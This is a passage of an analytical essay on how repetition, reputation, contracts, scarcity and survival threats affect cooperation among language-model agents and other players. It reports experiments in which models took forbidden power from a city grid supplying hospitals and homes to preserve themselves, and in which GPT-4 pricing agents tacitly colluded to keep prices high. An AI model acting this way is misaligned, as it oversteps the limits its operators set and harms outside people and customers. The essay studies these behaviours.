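The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They tried all combinations of models in each game, and each model made 8,586 decisions.

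In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, usually in 100 per cent of their decisions, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o still cooperated, in about half of its decisions, though in the public goods game it contributed only about a fifth of the time. The table shows what each arrangement added. A score of 0 means the players earned what they would if everybody defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everybody cooperated.

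| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent moves shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves shown too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners removed just over half the benefit of repetition when models saw only a partner's own record, and about 70 per cent when they saw more. In theory, the extra information should help. Suppose Alder learns that Birch defected last time. Birch may have been exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector, and Alder can only tell which if it knows what Birch's partner had done before. Without that knowledge, players who punish defectors get a bad reputation.

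The models used both kinds of record poorly. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected, which is harsh but discourages defection. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which removes the reason to earn a good reputation. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their explanations, and did not give reciprocity as a reason.

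Tewolde and colleagues also found that the models cooperated more under reputation when δ was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts. With fixed partners, changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. They suspect the models handle long histories badly. If so, the problem may be how the models process the records rather than reputation itself. Vallinder and Hughes, cited by Zúñiga Bolívar, did find clear differences between models under reputation and selection, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

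### Mediators, contracts and selection

Mediation and contracts worked better because they don't depend on players remembering one another. A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a rule known to everyone beforehand. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this rule, delegating never does worse than defecting, and does better if the other player also delegates.

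A contract can encourage cooperation by changing the payoffs. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 1.5 points, so that each ends up with 1.5. Defecting on a cooperator then earns less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector earns more than the 1 point from mutual defection, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

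The models had to design these arrangements themselves, then vote on the proposals. One good proposal was usually enough, because the other models tended to approve it. Contracts scored higher than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. But mediation depends on a mediator that keeps to its rule, and contracts depend on somebody to enforce the payments, and two rival companies might have neither.

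The researchers simulated selection over 1,000 steps, using a process much like Axelrod's ecological simulation but with models in place of programs. Selection strengthened whichever behaviour the games rewarded. In the single-round games, it removed GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. In the repeated games, it shifted the population towards models that cooperated with one another, and the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99.

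Selection could choose only among six models, none trained to exploit the others, so the score of 0.99 does not show that repetition protects cooperation from every competitor. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can support cooperation as an equilibrium (for reputation, if players also see the records of earlier partners), but point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium too.

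### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

Selection for higher scores might favour models that reason well, and some evidence suggests such models cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed seven copies of a model in a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and its members shared it equally. If all seven belonged to the same pool, an agent got back 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, and the other six shared 1.37.

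Before contributing, each agent chose between a pool whose members could reward or punish one another and a pool without sanctions. An agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take away three.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average and never free-rode. But the share of free riders was 69 per cent for o1-mini and 51 per cent for o1-preview, both OpenAI reasoning models.

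But o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, when it should have contributed less if reasoning itself caused free-riding. Its average contribution was 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, while its share of free riders went from 7 per cent to none and then to 30 per cent. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so some other feature of their training could explain the free-riding.

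In *CoopEval*, the newer models defected in single rounds whether or not they reasoned, which is another reason for doubt. *CoopEval* suggests that companies may now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. It also told models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. GPT-4o never free-rode in the 15-round game but did so about 80 per cent of the time in *CoopEval*'s single round. Since the model was the same, the game and the instructions must explain the difference.

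The generous models may also have been more vulnerable to free riders than they looked. Participants in the human experiment that the game was based on punished more often than they rewarded, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 almost never punished. This did no harm in a group of identical cooperators, but a free rider that joined them would rarely have been punished.

### Rivalry between groups

Some researchers argue that humans became cooperative because they dealt repeatedly with members of their own group while competing with other groups. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this idea in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* with three small open models (Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B).

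Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, each copy played all the others and pursued its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the higher team score, and copies played only members of the other team. In the third, copies played both teammates and members of the other team, and pursued both personal and team scores. The table shows how often they cooperated.

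| Model | Repetition only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, combining the two conditions produced more cooperation than either alone, mainly because teammates cooperated with one another. This did not hold for Cogito, which also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its moves may be weak evidence about strategy.

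Cooperation may have risen because players were trying to raise their team's total, rather than because they had rivals. With the standard payoffs, two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. A player trying to maximize its team's total should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even if there is no rival team. Tonini and Galke changed the goal, the opponents and the presence of a rival at the same time. To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experiment would need a condition in which a team tries to raise its total without competing.

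Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in opening rounds, when players did not yet know which team their opponent was on. This could reflect a more general increase in cooperation, but two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so the team score still gave them some reason to cooperate at first.

### Why independent learners often defect

Selection changes which agents are in a population, whereas training changes the agents themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different choices and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high scores. Independent learners do this while treating the other players as part of a fixed environment.

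Suppose Alder and Birch hand their decisions to two such learners, which both start by choosing almost at random. Birch's learner runs the tests with probability q, whatever Alder did before. Compared with running the tests, skipping them earns Alder's learner 2 points more if Birch tests and 1 point more if it doesn't, so the average gain is

2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q.

This is positive for every q, so Alder's learner skips the tests more and more often. Birch's learner does the same for the same reason. If either had learned to retaliate, the other would do better by cooperating, but each learns to defect before the other's retaliation can make defection the worse choice. Once both defect nearly all the time, neither gains by cooperating alone.

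In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, each to maximise its own score in 20-round games. Both ended up defecting and averaged 1 point a round.

### Learning to influence another learner

The learners in this example overlook the fact that their own behaviour affects what the other one learns. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which takes this effect into account. Let a and b stand for the numbers that determine Alder's and Birch's strategies, and V_A and V_B for their expected total scores. An ordinary learner adjusts a in the direction

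∂V_A(a, b)/∂a,

which raises Alder's score if Birch's strategy stays the same. LOLA instead uses

∂/∂a V_A(a, b + η ∂V_B(a, b)/∂b).

The added term is the learning step that Birch is about to take, and η is the size of that step. Alder therefore raises the score it expects after Birch has learned. If Alder becomes slightly more likely to retaliate, Birch will gain more from cooperating, so Birch's next step will make it cooperate more. LOLA accounts for this benefit, which an ordinary learner ignores. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, two LOLA learners playing each other arrived at tit-for-tat.

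LOLA requires a player to know how its opponent learns, relies on a noisy calculation, and looks only one step ahead. Later methods avoid these problems by letting the shaper, the player that tries to influence the other's learning, learn what works by trial and error. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. In each trial, an ordinary learner played five 20-round games against the shaper and updated after each game. The shaper updated only after all five, using its total score, so it could learn to accept an early loss if this changed its opponent's later behaviour.

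The results depended on the game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered the other model into an exploitable position. In a cooperative version of the game, and in one where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, shaping left both players better off. Influencing a partner's learning can therefore serve exploitation as well as cooperation. Extortion in evolving populations succeeded under a similar condition, when one side adapted faster than the other.

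Advantage Alignment, another training method descended from LOLA, also accounts for the other player's learning and aims for cooperation that others can't exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models opportunistic even when they had started out cooperative. Training them with Advantage Alignment led to higher joint scores and more resistance to greedy opponents.

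### When learners cooperate against customers

Independent learners sometimes learn to cooperate. In the best-known example, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing firms that let learning programs set their prices. Each program estimated how profitable each price would be, given the prices that all the firms had recently charged. The programs learned to cooperate as a cartel does, by keeping prices high, which is bad for the public.

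The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, yet they learned to charge more than competition would allow. In most settings they gained between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. They had learned to punish price cuts temporarily, like the firms in Green and Porter's model.

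These programs saw past prices, gave future profits a lot of weight and experimented for hundreds of thousands of periods, so they could learn that undercutting brings retaliation. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) later proved that, under certain conditions, a learner of this type playing against itself settles on win-stay, lose-shift instead of constant defection. Independent learning therefore often, but not always, leads to defection.

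Language models need far less practice to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. In some of their written plans, the agents gave the risk of a price war as a reason not to undercut competitors.

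Conditions such as long relationships, visible moves and reliable retaliation help Alder and Birch keep testing their systems, but they would also help the two keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own results, because mediators and contracts can also help agents collude at other people's expense.

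## How scarcity changes cooperation

Scarcity can change the payoff from each move, how long a player can survive being exploited, or the amount of a resource that all the players share. One of these changes can increase cooperation while another reduces it, so an experiment on scarcity is hard to interpret unless it separates them.

### When the payoffs fall

The grim-trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), stays the same if a shortage cuts T, R, P and S by the same proportion. It also stays the same if each payoff falls by the same number of points, because the formula contains only differences. Scarcity changes the threshold when it changes T − R and T − P by different proportions.

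The last column of the table shows how likely Birch must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for Alder to benefit from cooperating when δ = 0.9.

| Change | T | R | P | S | Grim-trigger threshold | How likely Birch must be to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.9% |
| All four halved | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.9% |
| All four 1 point lower | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 5.9% |
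| Only R falls | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 7.7% |
| Only S falls | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Only T falls | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 5.6% |
| Only P falls | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 2.4% |

Suppose a chip shortage makes testing 0.4 points more expensive. Only companies that test pay the extra cost, so R falls to 2.6 and S to −0.4. Alder and Birch then need a δ of at least 0.6 to cooperate, so a pair with a δ of 0.55 no longer can. But if the shortage mainly reduces how many customers a careless company can win, T falls and cooperation becomes easier.

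The timing of a shortage also matters, even when it cuts every payoff by the same proportion. Suppose δ is 0.6 and both companies learn that all payoffs will halve from the next round onward. If Alder keeps testing, it can expect 3 points now and 2.25 later, for a total of 5.25. If it skips the tests now, it can expect 5 points now and 0.75 later, for a total of 5.75. If the shortage had already arrived, the threshold for δ would still be 0.5 and the companies could have kept cooperating. An expected shortage can therefore end cooperation that would survive the shortage itself, because it reduces the future losses from retaliation but not the immediate gain from defecting.

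Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment in New York in effect tested what happens when only R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, is lowered, although they weren't studying scarcity. When the probability of another round (δ) was 3/4, first-round cooperation was 85 per cent in the group with the highest R and 26 per cent in the group with the lowest. The language models that Huynh and colleagues tested also reacted to payoff cuts that should make no difference, and other models may do the same.

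### When the players have no savings

An exploited player can retaliate only if it is still in the game. Suppose each company must give up 2 points at the end of every round and fails if it has fewer. When both test, each earns 3 and has 1 left. If Alder skips the tests while Birch runs them, Birch earns nothing. If Birch has no savings, it fails before it can retaliate, whether its strategy was tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

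Alder's decision then depends on M, the amount it would earn per round without Birch. Replacing P with M in the grim-trigger condition gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − M).

If M is 2, just enough to keep Alder in business, the threshold is 2/3. If M is 3 or more, Alder does better by defecting at any δ below 1, since it loses nothing by driving Birch out. But if Alder can't earn anything without a partner, the threshold falls to 0.4. Losing Birch would then be worse for Alder than mutual defection, so Birch's weakness would give Alder more reason to cooperate.

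With savings, Birch can retaliate again. If it has saved 2 points, it can survive one round of exploitation and retaliate in the next. Each further point allows another round of retaliation, because both companies earn 1 and pay 2 when neither tests. Suppose δ is 0.9, M is 3 and the two companies have equal savings. As calculated earlier, deterring Alder at that δ takes two rounds of retaliation, so Birch needs 3 points, or 4 to survive both rounds and go back to testing. If M is 4, Birch needs 6 points, enough for five rounds of retaliation.

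Companies that both test save 1 point a round, so a pair that starts with nothing is most vulnerable at the beginning. If scarcity raises the amount each must give up from 2 points to 3, they can't save anything. The same shortage can therefore end cooperation between two companies with few saved points but have little effect on two with many.

### The Energy Society

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) made language models' survival depend on their private energy reserves, and measured gifts rather than retaliation. Five small models each started with a supply of energy and played for up to 30 rounds. Generating words used energy, and larger models used more per word. Models could earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, which the experiment called jobs. A model that reached zero stopped until another donated energy to it.

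The researchers told each model to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. They then created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that were donations.

| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0% | 0% | 29% | 24% |
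| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

Whether the models donated at all depended on the goal they were given, and halving the number of jobs made little difference. Under the selfish goal, donations were almost as rare in the other versions of the experiment, where they never exceeded 1 per cent of any model's actions.

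Models with the group goal donated mainly to revive others. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting more energy from larger models, no model ran out of energy and none donated, even to raise the group's total. This kind of cooperation therefore required some hardship, but hardship did not produce it in models with a selfish goal.

The donations kept the larger models active for longer, but probably reduced the total the donors were supposed to maximise. Most donations went to the two largest models, which used energy fastest, and Gemma ran out in two of the five runs. With 12 jobs, the three smallest models earned more energy than they spent under the selfish goal, but none did under the group goal.

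Halving the jobs had mixed effects on survival. Under the selfish goal, the three smallest models still lasted all 30 rounds. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 14.0 active rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. Under the group goal, two of the small models went from earning less than they spent to earning about 1.3 units for each unit spent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there were only five runs and the results varied widely between them.

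The shortage was also milder than it sounds, because six jobs were still enough for each of the five models to take a different one. But models often chose the same job, and when several answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. Such clashes rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run under the selfish goal and from 8.6 to 10.0 under the group goal. A shorter list of jobs also took less energy to consider, which offset part of the lost income.

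Removing the extra charge for larger models affected survival much more clearly than halving the jobs did, so in this experiment what each model needed mattered more than how many jobs were available. The test does not show whether scarcity weakens reciprocity, because a player trying to raise the group's total may have reason to revive a partner that will never help it in return.

### When defection depletes a shared stock

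If defection today depletes a shared stock and leaves less for everybody tomorrow, the defector loses too, even before anyone retaliates. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues studied this in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018), using a stochastic game, in which the players' moves affect which game they play next.

In the simplest example, two players move between a rich game and a poor one. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a benefit of b₁ in the rich game or b₂ in the poor one. The next round is rich if both cooperate and poor if either defects. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, so defecting always gives a player a higher payoff within a single round.

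Suppose b₁ is 2, b₂ is 1.2 and c is 1, and both players use win-stay, lose-shift. If Alder defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The table compares Alder's earnings over those three rounds, after which play is the same in every case.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps cooperating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alder defects, and the game always stays rich | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
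| Alder defects, and defection depletes the stock | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Defecting is no worse than cooperating when the game always stays rich, but it costs Alder 0.8 points when the stock shrinks. In general, a very long game gives neither player a reason to defect if 3(b₁ − c) ≥ b₁ + (b₂ − c), which simplifies to

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

With a constant benefit b, the condition is b ≥ 2c. The condition is easier to satisfy in the changing game because b₂ is lower than b₁. In simulations with these numbers, Hilbe and colleagues found that the population moved quickly towards full cooperation, although neither game produced much cooperation when players played it every round.

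A permanent shortage instead favors defection. In a game that stays poor, Alder earns 0.6 points over three rounds by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting once. Depletion therefore supports cooperation only if the players can avoid or reverse it. Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight versions of the two-game model in which the number of cooperators fully determines the next game. Cooperation evolved in only two, and in both, mutual cooperation led to the rich game and mutual defection to the poor one.

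Players can also earn less when recovery is too easy. In another version, mutual cooperation in the poor game restored the rich game only with some probability, and players earned most when that probability was intermediate. If the stock always recovers at once, a defector loses little by depleting it.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection does damage. Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of four players who contributed to a common fund, which multiplied their contributions by up to 1.6. Players cooperated 90 per cent of the time when any defection immediately reduced the multiplier to its lowest value, 77 per cent when the damage grew gradually with the number of defectors, and 68 per cent when it was delayed. Under permanent abundance, where the multiplier stayed high even if players defected, they cooperated only 15 per cent of the time.

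Players may also not know the state of the stock. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found that in some games cooperation was possible only if players knew the state exactly, while in others they cooperated most when they knew nothing about it.

### Cycles of depletion and recovery

Depletion can also restore cooperation without any retaliation, if it changes which move pays more. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a population whose behaviour changes a shared environment, which in turn changes the payoffs. Let x be the share of cooperators and n the state of the stock, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). The share of cooperators changes at the rate

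x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff).

The payoffs depend on both x and n. The stock grows when x is above a tipping point and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose the standard payoffs apply when the stock is full, but T = 2, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1 apply when it is empty. In between, each payoff is an average of the two, weighted by n. Defecting instead of cooperating then gains Alder 3n − 1 points if Birch cooperates and 2n − 1 if Birch defects. Whatever Birch does, Alder does better by defecting when the stock is more than half full and by cooperating when it is less than a third full. A fishing crew could face such a reversal if the catch in an overfished sea no longer paid for the fuel, making it more profitable to stay in harbour.

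The result can be a cycle, as *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) describes. When the environment is rich, defectors take over and degrade it. Once it is poor, cooperators return and restore it, which lets defectors take over again. A researcher who saw only the first half of the cycle could mistake it for a lasting breakdown.

The outcome depends on how the resource changes. In the model by Weitz and colleagues, how fast the environment changes relative to the players' strategies does not affect whether the cycles persist. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* found that this relative speed becomes critical when the environment also changes on its own.

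This mechanism requires cooperation to pay more than defection in some conditions. Hilbe and colleagues point out that if players meet only once and defection always pays more, cooperators die out however the environment changes. In their model, defection always paid more within a round, so cooperation needed both repeated play and a resource stock that responded to players' choices. Selfish players have no reason to conserve a shrinking shared resource unless cooperation sometimes pays more, or they play repeatedly and their choices affect the stock.

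### Human and model groups after shocks

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of how groups of language models manage a shared resource. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) reports that GovSim's agents often took too much, and that communication was the main thing that helped them cooperate. The models tested are now old, so GovSim matters mainly as the starting point for later experiments.

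Experiments have produced conflicting results on how scarcity and threats to survival affect cooperation. Mohammadi and Yavari cite a 2025 study by Backmann and colleagues in which agents tended to defect when their survival was at stake. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2024 society simulation by Dai and colleagues in which scarce resources and a need to survive led to more cooperative social structures.

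*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in the same orchard game. Players collected apples from six trees. The apples grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left, but a tree died permanently if anyone took its last apple. A program that harvested without restraint played throughout. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of being removed.

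Human groups kept more apples and trees than the GPT-4 groups and coped better with the shocks. Letting people talk made only a modest difference. GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate did much worse as the shocks became more severe. Those that could communicate did better, but still did badly when shocks were both frequent and large. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people avoided taking the last apples, while the agents tended to take them.

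These results concern only the shared stock, because no player needed a minimum number of apples to stay in the game. They are weaker evidence about how the groups responded to scarcity. The researchers scored every group against the same baseline, so a group that always harvested too much would score badly even if the shocks did not change its behaviour. Every group also played the nine combinations of shocks in the same order, from mildest to harshest, which mixes the effect of severity with the effect of experience. People saw the orchard on a screen, while GPT-4 read a written description.

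The researchers then tested human groups in harder games, which were four times as long and had apples that grew back more slowly. They left out the GPT-4 agents, which had already exhausted the orchard in the shorter games. People kept about 60 per cent of the trees and a quarter of the apples. A resilience score of 1 means matching the undisturbed baseline, and groups that could talk scored above 0.79 under every combination of shocks. Without communication, scores dropped noticeably under one of the milder combinations but rose again under harsher ones, perhaps because participants had learned. People can evidently preserve a scarce resource, but the experiment doesn't show that scarcity made them more cooperative, because game length and growth rate changed together.

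### Four agents and one battery

Mohammadi and Yavari's own experiment combined a shared stock with private reserves. Four copies of the same model had to survive 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, which did not recharge, or give power to one another. They could also take 10 units from a city grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The researchers told the models that this was forbidden and harmed people.

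Each agent began with 30, 15 or 10 units, and the battery held the same amount as one agent. The researchers calculated that an agent needed 12.5 units to survive, so only agents that began with 10 needed more. All four could survive by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. The table shows how many times out of a possible 52 agent-turns each group used the forbidden grid, averaged over ten runs.

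| Model | Starting with 30 | Starting with 15 | Starting with 10 | Agents surviving when starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
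| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |

The four models at the bottom used the grid more when they had less power, while most of the others hardly changed. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that scarcity makes many models less ethical. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 72B and o4-mini were responding more to lower numbers than to an actual threat, since more than half of their increase in grid use came between 30 and 15 units, when everyone could still survive without taking anything.

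One log of four Gemini 2.0 Flash agents shows how this happened. Two agents each took the maximum from the battery in turn two, and it was empty by the next turn. All four agents used the grid from turn four until the end of the game. Yet one agent still had 17 units with ten turns to go, and in turn five it described 16 units as dangerously low.

The two agents that used the battery had already been taking as much as they could, so cooperation did not break down when all four agents changed course together. They may have done so because copies of one model often react in the same way to the same empty battery, rather than because one agent's defection set off the others.

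Using the grid harmed outsiders but left more battery power for the other agents, so it was also not defection in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma. A better measure of cooperation is how often the agents gave one another power, but in the basic experiment they almost never did, at any level of resources.

The agents gave more when their instructions said they would feel guilt after using the grid and satisfaction after giving or receiving power. In that version, Qwen 2.5 72B made 19.4 gifts per run when agents began with 30 units, 9.6 when they began with 15 and 1.9 when they began with 10. The average gift stayed between 2 and 3 units, so total giving fell because there were fewer gifts. Gemini 2.0 Flash made 4.5, 4.1 and 5.5 gifts at the same three levels. Scarcity therefore seems to have sharply reduced giving by Qwen but not by Gemini. The researchers cut the agents' reserves and the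 battery together, so it is unclear which cut caused Qwen's decline.

### Scarcity and people

Research on people also gives mixed results. Mohammadi and Yavari cite a 2023 paper by Ying Yang and colleagues as evidence that scarcity often leads to selfish and unethical behaviour. That paper examines whether people who have experienced scarcity behave this way because they think less about future consequences. In a repeated game, thinking less about the future would mean a lower δ, so scarcity could end cooperation without changing the payoffs, the players' savings or a shared stock.

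*Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, a 2024 review by Claudia Civai, Christian Elbaek and Valerio Capraro, explains both effects. Either is plausible even among purely selfish players. Scarcity gives them more reason to defect if it reduces what they gain from cooperating or leaves them unable to withstand being exploited, and more reason to cooperate if defecting would soon leave them with less. An experiment that makes participants poor without changing how their choices affect one another or a common resource tests neither incentive.

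## How a threat to survival changes cooperation

A company that runs short of money may recover, but one that fails earns nothing more and can neither repay cooperation nor punish a defection. We can include this danger in the grim-trigger comparison by giving every round a chance of ending the game in disaster.

### The grim-trigger condition with a hazard

Let h_C be the chance per round that disaster ends the game while both companies cooperate, and h_D the chance once either has defected. δ remains the chance of another round if no disaster strikes. While both companies test, the next round happens with probability δ(1 − h_C). After a defection, it happens with probability δ(1 − h_D). Suppose disaster strikes only after the companies have collected the round's payoffs, and neither earns anything afterwards. Against grim trigger, Alder then has no reason to defect when

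R/[1 − δ(1 − h_C)] ≥ T + δ(1 − h_D)P/[1 − δ(1 − h_D)].

This condition reduces to the original one when both hazards are zero. The table applies it at δ = 0.9 with the standard payoffs. The last column again shows how sure Alder must be that Birch plays grim trigger.

| Threat | Alder's total if it keeps cooperating | Alder's total if it defects | How likely Birch must be to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
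| None | 30 | 14 | 5.9% |
| Private, 10% a round | 15.8 | 9.3 | 13% |
| Private, 30% a round | 8.1 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Private, 50% a round | 5.5 | 5.8 | No likelihood is enough |
| Shared: any defection ends the game | 30 | 5 | 3.8% |
| Rival: S falls to −20 | 30 | 14 | 57% |
| Shared and rival together | 30 | 5 | 46% |

### Private threats

A private threat is equally likely to strike whatever the players do, so h_C and h_D are the same number, h. The condition becomes

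δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The danger has the same effect as a lower δ. At δ = 0.9, cooperation stops being an equilibrium once h exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent a round. If each company faces a separate danger, the limit falls to about 25 per cent each, because both must survive to meet again. Alder's potential earnings without Birch don't affect the comparison, because Alder is equally likely to end up alone whether it tests or not.

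Few companies face odds that bad, but smaller dangers can also undermine cooperation. A pair with a δ of 0.55 can sustain it only if the hazard is no more than 9 per cent. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is still an equilibrium with a 30 per cent hazard, but Alder must be 42 per cent sure that Birch will cooperate, compared with 6 per cent when there is no hazard.

### Shared threats

In the simplest shared threat, nothing happens while both companies test, but any defection ends the game for both. Then h_C is 0, h_D is 1, and Alder cooperates if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T, or

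δ ≥ (T − R)/T.

With the standard payoffs, the disaster lowers the required δ only from 0.5 to 0.4, because grim trigger already leaves a defector just 1 point a round and the disaster removes that point. If mutual defection paid 2.5 points, the same disaster would lower the required δ from 0.8 to 0.4. A shared threat therefore helps cooperation most when mutual defection would otherwise pay well. The threat also deters defection without retaliation, since Alder would lose its future payoffs even if Birch forgave it.

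Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Alder expects Birch to skip its tests, it expects the disaster to come whatever it does, so it does better to skip its own tests and get 1 last point instead of none.

A shared danger gives selfish players a reason to cooperate only to the extent that cooperating reduces it. If most of the danger remains, the threat can end cooperation even when defection would make it worse. Suppose δ is 0.6, so the companies would cooperate if there were no danger, but the hazard is 25 per cent a round while both test and 30 per cent after a defection. Alder can expect 5.5 points from cooperating and 5.7 from defecting, so it defects. If testing cut the hazard to 10 per cent, Alder could expect 6.5 points from cooperating and would do so again.

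### Rival threats

A rival threat makes it ruinous to cooperate with a defector. Lowering S, the payoff for doing so, from 0 to −20 doesn't change the grim-trigger condition, so two companies that were certain of each other would carry on as before. But the invasion threshold rises from 5.9 to about 57 per cent, and the confidence Alder needs in Birch rises with it.

An S of −20 represents something worse than going out of business. If exploitation only puts Alder out of business, Alder loses the 9 points it could still have expected from mutual defection. This is equivalent to an S of −9, at which Alder needs 38 per cent confidence (assuming the survivor earns no more alone than it would from mutual defection). The other 11 points represent losses beyond future earnings, such as what a state would lose if it were conquered.

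Real dangers can combine these effects. In the last row of the table, any defection destroys both companies' futures and exploitation is also ruinous. The shared danger lowers the confidence Alder needs, but only from 57 to 46 per cent. The predicted effect of an existential threat on cooperation therefore depends on whom the threat strikes, whether restraint makes it less likely, and how sure the players are of each other.

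### The security dilemma

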